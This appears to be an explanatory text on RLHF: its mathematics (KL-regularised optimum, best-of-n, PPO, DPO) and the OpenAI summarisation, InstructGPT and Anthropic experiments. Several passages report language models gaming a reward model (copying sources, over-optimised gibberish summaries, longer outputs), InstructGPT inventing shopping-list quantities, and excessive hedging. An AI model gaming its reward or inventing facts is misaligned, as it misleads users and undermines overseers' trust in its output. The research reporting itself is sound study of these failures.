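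As β shrinks, variety eventually falls. The bank answers are more mixed at β = 1 than before, because evasive answers had dominated, but at β = 0.25 nearly all of them are complete. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising the average score pushes models towards collapse, and that the KL penalty only opposes this and needs careful tuning. *Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* (2026) adds that the objective does not require a policy to cover the full range of acceptable answers, and that RLHF often produces models whose answers vary little.

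Under the formula, two responses with the same score keep their original probability ratio. Variety among good answers disappears when the reward model scores some of them slightly higher and β is small enough to magnify the difference. With β = 0.05, a score gap of only 0.1 multiplies the ratio by 7.4. The formula magnifies the reward model's mistakes in the same way, which is how over-optimization can begin.

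### Best-of-n sampling

The simplest way to use a score is to generate n responses and keep the one with the highest score. If each response has a 10% chance of being complete, at least one complete response appears in 34% of sets of 4 (1 − 0.9⁴) and 81% of sets of 16 (1 − 0.9¹⁶). If the reward model ranks the responses correctly, those are also the chances that the user gets a complete one.

Selecting the best response changes the distribution of answers that users see, even though the model stays the same. Researchers often measure the size of that change with the formula

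KL = log n − (n−1)/n

which gives 0.64 for n = 4 and 1.84 for n = 16. Many papers treated this as exact until Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is only an upper bound. It is nearly exact when the same response is unlikely to appear twice in a set, which requires n² times the probability of the most likely response to be far below 1. If no response has a probability above one in a million, the formula is out by at most 0.02 at n = 100.

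The formula can be badly wrong for short answers. Beirami and colleagues consider a model that gives a better or a worse answer with equal probability. The true KL cannot exceed log 2, or about 0.69, but the formula grows without limit. In the bank example, where answers of the same kind have the same score, the true values are 0.52 and 1.62.

With a correct measure of distance, one can compare best-of-n sampling with the ideal solution to the RLHF objective. Best-of-4 raises the average score of the bank answers from 0.50 to 1.21, while the highest average any policy could reach at the same distance from the reference model is about 1.26. Beirami and colleagues cite experiments in which best-of-n achieved higher win rates than reinforcement learning at a given distance. They also prove that the win rate of best-of-n against the reference model cannot exceed n/(n+1), which is 80% for n =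 4 and 94% for n = 16. These win rates measure how often a response gets the higher score, not whether people agree with the reward model.

A variant called soft best-of-n sampling gets even closer to the ideal solution. It chooses among the n responses at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(score/λ), where λ plays the role of β. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proves that the result approaches π\* as n grows, with an error of order 1/n. For scores between 0 and 1, 16 samples guarantee a KL error below 0.09 when λ = 0.5, but the same guarantee takes more than 60,000 samples when λ = 0.1. Both methods generate n responses for every question, whereas reinforcement learning does its extra computation during training and then generates one response per question.

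### What PPO adds

The policy-gradient formula assumes that the responses came from the current policy. After one update they no longer do, and generating new ones is slow. PPO gets more out of each batch, typically one to four updates, by correcting for the change. It multiplies each token's weight by the ratio

ratio = π(token) / π_old(token)

where π_old is the policy that generated the batch.

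Very large ratios can cause destructive updates, so PPO also clips them. With a common setting of 0.2, PPO stops raising the probability of a token with a positive weight once its ratio passes 1.2, and stops lowering the probability of a token with a negative weight once its ratio falls below 0.8. For example, a token with a positive weight that starts at a probability of 0.10 rises until it reaches about 0.12, then stops rising until the next batch. If an update has moved a token in the wrong direction, PPO still corrects it.

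Clipping limits how much the policy changes on each batch, but these changes can add up. A token whose probability rises 20% on every batch goes from 0.01 to 0.10 in 13 batches. The KL penalty limits the total change because it always compares the policy with the same reference model. PPO usually applies this penalty token by token, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes.

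PPO also tries to assign credit to each token separately. It trains an additional network, the value function, to predict from the text so far how well the response will eventually score. In the Canberra example, the prediction might fall from 1.0 just before the date to 0.9 after "1788". That drop counts against the date, even though the response as a whole scored well. The method depends on accurate predictions, and Lambert says that researchers have not settled on good practices for training value functions from language models. The value function is also a fourth large model, alongside the policy, the reward model and the reference model.

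DeepSeek's alternative, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), doesn't use the value function. It compares each response's score with the scores of other responses to the same prompt and divides the difference by the spread of those scores. In its usual form, it gives every token in a response the same weight. Lambert also reports that developers use KL penalties less as training has shifted towards problems with checkable answers, and that many leave them out.

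Even in ordinary RLHF, the KL penalty may matter less than the algebra implies. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that an explicit penalty often changes little compared with stopping training at a chosen KL distance. In the results it describes, the penalty produced a higher reward-model score at a given distance but did not improve the true reward. The formula for π\* is therefore best read as describing the distribution that maximizes the objective, and developers who stop early may end up with a different one.

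### DPO without a separate reward model

DPO uses the same solution in reverse. Taking the logarithm of the formula for π\* and solving for the score gives

r(x,y) = β log [π\*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

A policy and a reference model together therefore determine a score for every response, apart from the term with Z. That term is a sum over all possible responses and is too expensive to compute. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two scores, and Z is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels:

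P(A preferred to B) = σ( β log [π\*(A|x) / π_ref(A|x)] − β log [π\*(B|x) / π_ref(B|x)] )

The bank example confirms this. At β = 1, the probability of the complete answer rises from 0.10 to 0.343, and the log of that ratio is log 3.43 ≈ 1.23. The probability of the vague answer rises from 0.30 to 0.379, and the log of that ratio is about 0.23. The difference is 1, which equals the gap between their scores.

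DPO replaces π\* with the policy being trained and minimises the usual loss for comparisons:

loss = −log σ( β log [π(chosen|x) / π_ref(chosen|x)] − β log [π(rejected|x) / π_ref(rejected|x)] )

The model generates no responses during training. Rafailov and colleagues used β = 0.1 by default. At that setting, a score gap of 1 corresponds to a change of about 22,000-fold in the relative probability of two whole responses. A 200-token response can produce this change with an average increase of only about 5% in the probability of each token.

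The parameter update is close to that of ordinary supervised training. It adds the gradient that would make the chosen response more probable, subtracts the gradient that would make the rejected one more probable, and multiplies the result by a weight. The weight is large when the policy ranks the pair wrongly and small when the policy ranks it correctly by a wide margin. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could cause the model to degenerate.

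| Method | Where the text comes from | Weight on ∇log π(y\|x) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Examples | 1 |
| Rejection sampling | The model's own responses | 1 if kept, 0 if discarded |
| Policy gradient | The current model's responses | r − b |
| DPO | Fixed pairs of responses | Positive for the chosen response, equal and negative for the rejected one |

DPO and RLHF have the same ideal solution, but only if the Bradley–Terry model is right, the policy can represent any distribution, and the comparisons cover the responses that matter. With limited data, the two methods can produce different policies. The DPO loss depends only on how probable the chosen response is relative to the rejected one, so it falls even if the chosen response becomes half as probable, as long as the rejected one becomes, say, a tenth as probable. The lost probability goes to other responses, which nobody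 may have compared. In RLHF, the policy would at some point generate those responses, and the reward model would score them.

### RLHF as Bayesian updating

The formula for π\* has the same form as Bayes' rule, in which a prior multiplied by a likelihood and divided by a constant gives a posterior. The reference model is the prior, exp(r/β), computed from the reward, is the likelihood, and π\* is the posterior. Korbak and colleagues argue that Bayesian updating is the best way to understand RLHF. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) notes that the formula was already known in research that treats control as a form of inference, and that its proof is the same one that justifies variational inference, a standard way of approximating a posterior.

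In the bank example, the evidence would be an inspector's approval of an answer. Subtracting 2 from every score doesn't change the probabilities that RLHF aims for, and exponentiating the results gives 0.14 for an evasive answer, 0.37 for a vague one and 1 for a complete one. If the inspector approved answers with these probabilities, about 29% of the reference model's answers would pass. Of those, 28% would be evasive, 38% vague and 34% complete, which are the probabilities that RLHF aims for at β = 1.

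This view separates two kinds of failure. The target distribution can be wrong because the reward model misjudges answers, or training can fail to reach the target. It also treats methods that train the model and methods that only select among its outputs as different ways of approximating the same distribution.

Korbak and colleagues go further and conclude that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. They argue that maximising reward without a KL penalty makes models degenerate, while a method that minimises a different divergence, and is not reinforcement learning, gets comparable results. They infer that RLHF succeeds because it minimises a divergence, not because it maximises reward. This explains well why RLHF models stay fluent, but less convincingly why they become more helpful. Both methods include the scores in their target, and a policy that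 only minimised its divergence from the reference model would never improve.

Halving β has exactly the same effect as updating twice on the same scores. In the table, applying the β = 1 update to its own result gives the β = 0.5 row. A Bayesian would not count the same evidence twice, but developers choose β by seeing what works. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account offers little guidance on such choices.

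They also say it does not explain why Anthropic researchers found that the average reward rose roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence during training. The formula for π\* partly explains this pattern. For small changes, it implies that the gain in average score is about √(2 × variance of the scores × KL). In the bank example, the gain divided by the square root of the KL stays between 1.01 and 1.06 at all three values of β. The formula doesn't explain why the pattern holds throughout a real training run, when the policy has not yet reached π\*.

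A model that cannot represent the target distribution may end up far from it. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports experiments with very small models that predict each symbol from only the one before, using a score that marks outputs as valid or invalid. Across eight random starting models, training with a heavily weighted reward brought validity close to 100%, but variety collapsed and the model moved away from the target. Models of the same size could have come much closer to the target, but the one that fit it best by forward KL produced valid outputs only 43% of the time. For someone who wants one valid answer, the collapsed model is more helpful, even though it approximates the target less well.

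## Experiments on summaries judged by people

The first large test of how much a score improves a model's answers, as judged by people, used summaries. Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI released the results in September 2020, two years before ChatGPT. They compared models trained to predict Reddit users' summaries of their own posts with models also trained on people's choices between summaries.

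Summaries suit this kind of test because they are short and a rater can check them against the source. Researchers had usually graded them with ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written reference. OpenAI hoped to produce summaries better than the references, and ROUGE can't measure that.

### A first attempt that rewarded copying

Several of the same researchers had tried this a year earlier, with a worrying result. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues started with a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Raters from the data-labelling company Scale AI picked the best of four summaries of a Reddit post or news article. After the model was trained on 60,000 of these choices, raters preferred its summaries to the human-written references for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles.

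The trained model had mostly learned to copy, taking whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% of the time on news. It also lost to a program that printed the first three sentences of the text, by 45% to 55% on Reddit and 40% to 60% on news. That program beat the reference summaries more often than the model did, so the model's 96% win rate against them is little evidence that it summarised well.

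One advantage of copying is that copied sentences are usually true. The researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind and found that the copying model was accurate on 26 Reddit posts and 29 news articles, compared with 8 and 19 for a supervised model. They had instructed raters to penalise inaccuracy but had not mentioned copying.

Accuracy can't explain why raters preferred copied sentences to the reference summaries, which the researchers considered accurate and better at conveying the overall message. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) suggests that raters wanted to work quickly and could do so by choosing whichever summary copied from the source text. Reinforcement learning succeeded in producing the kind of summaries raters chose, but their choices were a poor guide to what the researchers wanted.

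### The 2020 experiment

For the next study, OpenAI put much more effort into the raters. It hired about 80 contractors and paid them by the hour, according to *Learning to summarize with human feedback*. Researchers trained them, answered their questions in a shared chat room, held video calls with them and tracked how often the contractors' choices matched their own.

The data came from Reddit posts whose authors had added a short summary labelled "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"). Stiennon and colleagues filtered these to 123,169 posts with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens, a narrow range meant to limit the influence of length. The supervised models learned to produce these summaries by next-token prediction.

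The two feedback models, with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters, started as supervised models and then went through the rest of the RLHF pipeline. These steps used about 64,800 comparisons from the raters and a million generated summaries in each PPO run, and took about 320 GPU-days for the larger model.

Raters preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter feedback model's summaries to the posters' own 61% of the time. For a supervised model with about ten times as many parameters, the figure was 43%. These percentages don't directly measure how often the smaller model would beat the larger one, but if the raters' choices followed the Bradley–Terry model, the smaller model would win about 67% of the time. Raters preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter feedback model's summaries to the posters' own 70% of the time.

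Raters also graded summaries from 1 to 7. They gave the top mark to 45% of the larger feedback model's summaries, 20% of those from the supervised model of the same size, and 23% of the references. The supervised model, trained by next-token prediction to imitate the references, nearly matched their quality. Reddit users had written those references quickly and without pay. The feedback models started from that level and went well beyond it, but they still made factual mistakes.

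Stiennon and colleagues tested the models on news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail to see whether they had learned something about summarising in general or just about Reddit. The articles are more than twice as long as the Reddit posts and written in a very different style. With no further training, the feedback models produced summaries nearly as good as the human-written references. When raters' scores were adjusted for length, the 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries scored above the references. This is good evidence that the models had learned more than Reddit's style, although their pretraining data had included plenty of news articles.

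Other researchers have reproduced the main pattern. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) rebuilt the pipeline with open models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, using four random seeds for each size. Quality again rose with model size, and the two larger models beat OpenAI's released 1.3-billion-parameter model. However, GPT-3.5 judged the summaries, so the study replicates the training more than the human judgments.

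### Log probability against the reward model

Win rates compare two finished models that differ in several ways. Another of the 2020 experiments comes closer to testing whether predicting text and judging it are the same skill. Stiennon and colleagues took pairs of summaries written by feedback-trained models and tried to predict which of the two a rater had preferred. They could pick either the summary with the higher log probability under the supervised model or the one with the higher score from the reward model.

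The reward model agreed with the raters 62% of the time, while log probability agreed at most 50%, which is no better than chance.

These comparisons were hard, and at 62% the reward model predicted a person's choice about as well as another person did. Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, report that OpenAI's researchers agreed with one another on only about 65% of comparisons between two samples from a single feedback-trained policy. They agreed about 80% of the time on the easiest kind of comparison, a supervised sample against a reference. If people err independently and equally often, 65% agreement means that each picks the better summary about 77% of the time. Even a perfect judge would then match any one of them only 77% of the time, which leaves the reward model some room to improve.

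Some of the disagreement was probably over summaries that were equally good. In the released data, 22 people compared two summaries of a post about a road trip across the United States and split 11 to 11. On another pair, about a relationship with a married man, all 22 chose the same summary. Gooding and Mansoor trained four reward models on 2,000 comparisons each. The model trained on the most disputed pairs was clearly the least accurate, but the most accurate model was trained on pairs that ranged from disputed to unanimous. Reward models may learn little about subtle differences between summaries from comparisons that everyone finds easy.

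The choice of comparisons used to train a reward model also affected what its scores measured. On a separate set of news summaries graded by experts, the reward model trained on the full range of pairs had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the experts' ratings of relevance, while the best version of ROUGE reached 0.41. For factual consistency with the source, the same reward model reached only 0.35, compared with 0.59 for the best version of ROUGE and 0.75 for a reward model trained on the pairs with the most agreement.

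The failure of log probability matters more for the main question than the exact accuracy of the reward model. Among fairly good summaries, the likelihood that a Reddit user would have written one is almost useless for judging which is better. This weakness may not apply to all next-token prediction, because the supervised model had learned from ordinary Reddit users. A model trained on summaries by skilled writers might give higher probabilities to the summaries that raters like.

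### Longer summaries

Although the summaries in the data varied little in length, raters tended to prefer longer ones, and the feedback models learned to write summaries close to the length limit. *SLiC-HF* (Zhao, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) reports an average of 33.0 words for summaries from OpenAI's larger feedback model, 24.6 for those from its supervised counterpart, and 27.1 for the reference summaries.

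Stiennon and colleagues estimated what the win rates would be if the summaries were equally long. The larger feedback model's win rate against the references fell from 70% to about 65%, and length explained about a third of the gap between feedback and supervised training at that size. The gap should shrink by more than those five points because the supervised summaries were shorter than the references, so correcting for length should also raise the supervised model's win rate.

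It isn't clear that the whole length effect should be subtracted. Eight more words can make a summary more helpful by including a fact the reader needs, though someone skimming a hundred posts might reasonably want the shorter one. The corrected figure measures only how well the models use the same space, and the feedback model is still better by a wide margin.

In this experiment, the 48-token limit kept the problem small. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) describes a later run on the same task. When the researchers removed the KL penalty, summaries more than quadrupled in length and won less often.

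### Optimizing the score too far

Stiennon and colleagues also tested how far they could optimize against the reward model before its scores stopped predicting raters' preferences. They trained a series of policies with weaker and weaker KL penalties and asked raters to judge the summaries.

Up to a point, raters preferred summaries that the reward model scored higher. The best summaries had predicted scores at about the 99th percentile of the reference summaries. Beyond that point, raters liked the summaries less as the predicted scores kept rising, and eventually the scores were negatively correlated with the raters' preferences.

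One post came from a 28-year-old asking whether it was too late to take up gymnastics. An over-optimized summary of it begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons" and ends with a demand to change a policy that the post never mentions. The summary is packed with details about the poster, which may be why the reward model scored it well. Raters would have rejected it immediately, but few if any of the comparisons used to train the reward model contained anything like it, so the model had little or no training signal to score such text low.

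The 61% and 70% win rates therefore depend on stopping the optimization in time. The reward model's score doesn't show when to stop, so people have to rate the summaries again. Even so, people preferred summaries optimized against the reward model to summaries optimized against ROUGE, the older automatic metric.

### An unequal budget of human data

The most serious gap in the 2020 experiment is that it didn't include a supervised model trained on high-quality demonstrations collected with a budget similar to that for the human feedback. Both kinds of model learned from the same Reddit summaries, but only the feedback models also learned from 64,800 judgements by trained, paid raters who had been told what OpenAI meant by a good summary. OpenAI acknowledged the gap and attributed it to cost.

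The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of scoring from that of extra human data. The raters' knowledge of what makes a good summary might have helped just as much if they had written summaries instead of choosing between them. The supervised model was trained without that knowledge. The evaluation also put it at a disadvantage, because the judges came from the same pool of contractors whose preferences the feedback models had been trained to satisfy. Ziegler and colleagues had already called this kind of evaluation "perilous" in the 2019 study.

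If writing a summary takes three times as long as comparing two, the hours spent on 64,800 comparisons would have been enough to write about 21,600 new demonstrations for the missing baseline. That is far fewer than the 123,169 posts, but the supervised model's main handicap was the quality of its examples, and careful writers working to OpenAI's definition would have produced the new ones.

A year later, OpenAI ran a version of this test in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021). The same trained labellers wrote summaries of passages from books and compared summaries written by models. The researchers trained some six-billion-parameter models on demonstrations alone, and others on half as many demonstrations followed by reinforcement learning on an equal number of comparisons. They told labellers to judge each summary given its length, and length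 then had no significant effect on the ratings.

A demonstration took about 6.5 minutes, including reading the passage. A comparison took about 1.8, because labellers could read a passage once and compare three summaries of it. Those timings imply roughly the following amounts of work:

| Total labels | Time if all are demonstrations | Time if half are comparisons | Better summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
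| 10,000 | 1,080 hours | 690 hours | About equal |
| 20,000 | 2,170 hours | 1,380 hours | Half comparisons |

With 10,000 labels, training partly on comparisons worked about as well as training only on demonstrations and took a third less time. With 20,000, the model trained partly on comparisons was significantly better, because additional demonstrations had begun to bring diminishing gains. Wu and colleagues point out that this happened even though a comparison carries less than one bit of information, while a written summary may carry thousands.

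So extra human data cannot be the whole explanation, at least for this task. The result fits the theory that demonstrations are better for introducing good answers and scores are better for choosing among them. A developer with a small budget and a weak model would have had little reason to prefer comparisons, except their lower cost.

The book experiment still changed both the data and the training method, since the model learned from the comparisons only through a reward model and reinforcement learning. How a developer uses the comparisons can matter a great deal. Zhao and colleagues later showed raters four summaries of each Reddit post. The raters chose the summary from a model trained on ranked pairs 73% of the time, and the one from a model given further supervised training on only the top-ranked samples 5% of the time.

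## Experiments on general requests judged by people

In early 2022 OpenAI reported a test of the same method beyond the narrow task of summarization. It used the kinds of requests its customers were sending, such as writing stories, answering questions, listing ideas and rewriting passages. OpenAI named the resulting models InstructGPT and made them the default on its API, the service that lets other companies build on its models. This is the founding result for RLHF on open-ended requests. The test also included a supervised model, so it gives some evidence of what the scores added.

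### The InstructGPT experiment

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) started from GPT-3 models with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters. They hired about 40 contractors who had done well on a screening test, gave them detailed instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room. Most of the prompts came from customers who had tried an early version of the models on OpenAI's test page. About 46% of the customers' prompts asked for a piece of text, 12% were open questions and 11% asked for ideas.

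The contractors wrote demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts. For 33,000 prompts, they ranked between four and nine responses from best to worst. A ranking of four responses contains 6 comparisons and one of nine contains 36, so the reward model had between roughly 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons to learn from, minus any ties. The reinforcement learning stage used 31,000 customer prompts, which needed no human labels.

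The RLHF model therefore had far more human data than the supervised one, as in the summary experiment. Contractors wrote almost 90% of the demonstration prompts, whereas customers supplied 80% of the comparison prompts and all the reinforcement learning prompts. The test prompts also came from customers, but not from any whose prompts were in the training data. Some of RLHF's advantage may therefore come from training on more realistic requests.

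Ouyang and colleagues compared four versions of the model: GPT-3, GPT-3 with a prefix of worked examples to encourage it to follow instructions, GPT-3 with supervised fine-tuning, and InstructGPT. Two of the researchers had each spent an hour looking for a good prefix, and the team used the one with the highest reward-model score.

### What RLHF added to supervised fine-tuning

The best-known finding is that raters preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. That is a comparison with a base model. The results for the largest InstructGPT allow a fairer one:

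| Opponent (all 175 billion parameters) | How often raters preferred InstructGPT |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 85 ± 3% |
| GPT-3 with a prefix of examples | 71 ± 4% |
| GPT-3 after supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations | 73.4 ± 2% |
| GPT-3 after fine-tuning on FLAN | 78 ± 4% |
| GPT-3 after fine-tuning on T0 | 79 ± 4% |

The most important result is in the third row, where raters preferred the RLHF model's response to the supervised model's nearly three times out of four. This is a large gain, but well below the usually quoted 85%.

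FLAN and T0 are collections of public language-processing tasks, such as classification and question answering, rewritten as instructions. Ouyang and colleagues trained models on about a million examples from each, and these models did worse than one trained by supervised fine-tuning on 13,000 demonstrations. They note that classification and question answering made up only about 18% of customers' requests. Training on more examples with next-token prediction does little for helpfulness if the examples don't resemble the requests.

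The win rates do not fit well on a single scale of model quality. Raters ranked the supervised model above GPT-3 with a prefix, yet InstructGPT's win rate was no higher against GPT-3 with a prefix than against the supervised model. The FLAN and T0 models won 29.8% and 26.8% of their comparisons with the supervised model, and InstructGPT won 73.4% of its own. From these rates, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that InstructGPT should beat FLAN and T0 87% and 88% of the time, about nine percentage points more than it did. Any estimate that combines win rates against a common opponent, including the 67% figure given earlier for summaries, could be off by a similar amount.

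The researchers chose the supervised baseline by its reward-model score, so it had already benefited a little from the human comparisons. RLHF started from a different supervised model, which had two passes over the demonstrations with some pretraining text mixed in, while the baseline had 16. The 73.4% therefore comes from comparing two separately tuned versions of the same base model, which is fairer to supervised training than a simple before-and-after test would have been.

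Rater disagreement pulls any win rate towards 50%. The contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. If they err independently and equally often, each picks the better response about 84% of the time, and a win rate of 73.4% would mean that the RLHF response was actually better for about 85% of requests. This is only a rough estimate, because some disagreement reflects differences in taste, where neither response is simply better.

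### The equivalent in model size

Another measure of the gain is how much larger a model would have to be to match it without RLHF. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, used other researchers' published results to estimate this for many techniques. They estimated that the RLHF step in InstructGPT improved ratings more than a 130-fold increase in model size would have. For supervised fine-tuning, compared with GPT-3 with a prefix, the equivalent increase was more than 30-fold. They multiplied the two to get a total of more than 3,900-fold.

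Davidson and colleagues based their calculation on win rates read from a chart in the InstructGPT paper. Moving from supervised training to RLHF raised the win rate by more than moving from the smallest size of GPT-3 to the largest. The largest has about 130 times as many parameters as the smallest, and every size was trained on the same 300 billion tokens, so training the largest took about 130 times as much computation.

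Training every model on the same amount of text is convenient, but it also weakens the comparison. The smallest model was trained on about 230 tokens per parameter, and the largest on fewer than two. Developers who spend 130 times as much today would also use more text, and would get more improvement for their money. Davidson and colleagues warn that comparing models that were not trained in the most efficient way can distort their estimates.

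A large multiple can also mean that model size has little effect on ratings. When asked to explain the moon landing to a child, GPT-3 wrote a list of similar exercises, and a larger base model might just write a better list. If ratings barely rise with size, matching even a modest improvement would take an enormous increase in size.

Davidson and colleagues also call the metric "overly optimistic", because reinforcement learning had optimised for exactly what the raters were judging. They found no gain on many standard benchmarks. The 3,900 figure has even weaker support because it assumes that gains from different techniques multiply, but they suspect that returns diminish when developers combine several.

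The estimate does support the conclusion that, in 2022, human feedback could raise ratings with far less computation than a bigger model would need, though it could not replace the knowledge that a bigger model brings. By Ouyang and colleagues' figures, training the largest InstructGPT with RLHF took 1.6% as much computation as pretraining GPT-3, and supervised fine-tuning took 0.13%. OpenAI argued that so little training could hardly have taught the model much, and that it mostly "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had.

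### Worse predictions, better answers

In the supervised stage, Ouyang and colleagues found that human ratings and reward-model scores kept improving with further training even as next-token prediction got worse. They measured next-token loss on demonstrations kept out of training. This loss was lowest after one pass over the training demonstrations and rose with each further pass, which is the usual sign of overfitting. They trained the final supervised model for 16 passes.

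It may seem odd that a model can get worse at predicting good answers while giving better ones. A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose a held-out demonstration has ten tokens, and more training changes the model's probabilities like this:

| | Nine ordinary tokens | One surprising token | Average loss | Expected matches out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 0.60 each | 0.05 | 0.76 | 5.5 |
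| Later in training | 0.90 each | 0.001 | 0.79 | 8.1 |

The later model is much more likely to produce the expected token in nine places out of ten. Its loss is higher because it assigns almost no probability to the token in the tenth, and the logarithm makes the loss there very large. If that token was "big" where the model would have written "large", the higher loss does the user no harm. The user also benefits from the model's greater confidence in the other places, because it produces unlikely text less often.

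It is unknown whether this happened inside InstructGPT, but the result is strong evidence that held-out loss is a poor guide to helpfulness. The researchers agreed and chose among their supervised models by reward-model score, which predicted human preferences better than held-out loss did.

Those 16 passes were still next-token prediction on demonstrations, so the finding does not simply count against supervised training. A researcher who stopped at the lowest loss would have had a worse supervised model and would have overestimated the gain from RLHF. Supervised training lacked a good way to tell when to stop, and a reward model can provide one without any reinforcement learning.

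### Made-up facts

The supervised model made things up least often, according to the figures in OpenAI's announcement. InstructGPT did so about half as often as GPT-3, and reports of the experiment often mention this as a benefit of RLHF. Raters checked for invented information in tasks such as summarising, where the response should use only what the prompt contains. The first two rows below combine all three model sizes. The other rows are for the largest models on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions, many of which people might answer with a popular misconception.

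| | GPT-3 | Supervised | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented information | 41.4% | 7.8% | 17.2% |
| Suitable for a customer assistant | 81.1% | 88.0% | 90.2% |
| TruthfulQA: true | 28.4% | 51.5% | 71.2% |
| TruthfulQA: true and informative | 25.1% | 27.1% | 68.9% |

The text of the paper gives a slightly higher rate of invention for InstructGPT, 21%. By either figure, the RLHF model invented information more than twice as often as the supervised one. Supervised fine-tuning produced the whole improvement over GPT-3, and RLHF reversed part of it.

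In one example from the paper, a contractor asked for a shopping list based on a stuffed zucchini recipe that gave hardly any quantities. The contractor's demonstration named only the nine ingredients. InstructGPT wrote a neat list with invented quantities, including 8 zucchini, a pound of ground beef and 8 ounces of mushrooms. A shopper might well find that list more useful at first glance.

Two things could explain why the model trained with RLHF made up information more often than the supervised model. The researchers told contractors to put helpfulness first when ranking responses for the reward model, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first on most tasks in the final evaluation. The reward model had therefore learned a somewhat different standard from the one used in the test. The supervised model may also have made up less because it said less. On TruthfulQA, an answer such as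 "I have no comment" counts as true, and only about half of the supervised model's true answers were also informative, compared with 97% of InstructGPT's.

RLHF raised the share of TruthfulQA answers that were both true and informative from 27% to 69%, while supervised fine-tuning had hardly changed it. Automatic judges graded these answers, and the questions test general knowledge rather than faithfulness to a text. So RLHF made the model better at avoiding popular falsehoods but worse at sticking to a source text. Raters told to value truth highly still preferred the RLHF model's responses overall.

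Ouyang and colleagues also suspected that their instructions to contractors had made InstructGPT hedge too much. They had told the contractors to reward humility about uncertain matters, and the reward model may have learned to score hedged answers higher. For example, when asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT answered that there was no way to predict the result accurately, listed several factors and only then mentioned that the pumpkin might be obliterated.

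### Other raters and other tests

The contractors who judged InstructGPT had also supplied its training data, so the model might have learned their tastes. To check this, Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group who had produced none of the data and had not taken the screening test. These raters preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the first group did. They agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, slightly more often than the first group.

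As a second check, the researchers divided the contractors into five groups and trained reward models on the choices of four groups at a time. The models correctly predicted the choices of contractors in those four groups 72.4% of the time, and of contractors in the fifth group 69.6% of the time. The drop of about three points suggests that most of what the models learned was common to all the contractors.

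This is weaker evidence about people in general, because the second group came through the same two companies, and most of the contractors who answered a survey were under 35 and from Southeast Asia or the United States. More importantly, none of them had written the customers' prompts. A contractor reading a request for a polite email has to guess who will receive it and why, so the ratings measure how helpful a response looks to an informed stranger.

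RLHF also made the model worse at some things that raters were not judging. These are scores for the largest models when the prompt included a few solved examples:

| | GPT-3 | Supervised | RLHF alone | RLHF with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD v2 (questions about a passage) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (questions that need some arithmetic) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
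| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

The last column shows the version OpenAI called InstructGPT. During reinforcement learning, the researchers also trained this model to predict pretraining text, using eight passages for every response it generated. This restored most of the lost scores and made little difference to the human ratings. A stronger KL penalty did not work as well. In tests on the smallest model, even a penalty 100 times the normal size did not restore the scores, and it sharply reduced the reward.

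The most famous RLHF model was trained with RLHF and next-token prediction at the same time, because RLHF alone damaged skills that next-token prediction preserved.

### Anthropic's assistant and weekly retraining

Anthropic published a similar experiment a few weeks later, with a different baseline. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) asked crowdworkers to hold open-ended conversations with models of up to 52 billion parameters and, at each turn, to choose the more helpful and honest of two responses. The instructions were much looser than in the earlier experiment, and workers mostly decided for themselves what "helpful" meant.

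Bai and colleagues started with a model trained to behave as though every conversation began with a long prompt showing how a good assistant talks. They call this context distillation and compare it to simple prompting. They did not fine-tune the model on human demonstrations, so their baseline is closer to GPT-3 with a prefix than to a model trained on them, and the experiment cannot measure how much RLHF adds to supervised fine-tuning.

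Crowdworkers preferred the RLHF models to the context-distilled baseline, as measured by Elo scores. These scores come from chess and are based on the Bradley–Terry model, expressed in different units. A model with a 100-point lead should win 64% of comparisons, and one with a 400-point lead should win ten comparisons for every one it loses.

The crowdworkers liked the models still more when Anthropic repeated the process. About once a week, the researchers trained a new reward model and a new policy on the latest comparisons, then had the crowdworkers talk to the new policy. The crowdworkers were therefore comparing better responses in each round. Since the repeated rounds also produced more data, Bai and colleagues ran a controlled version with the amount of data held fixed, which supported the same conclusion.

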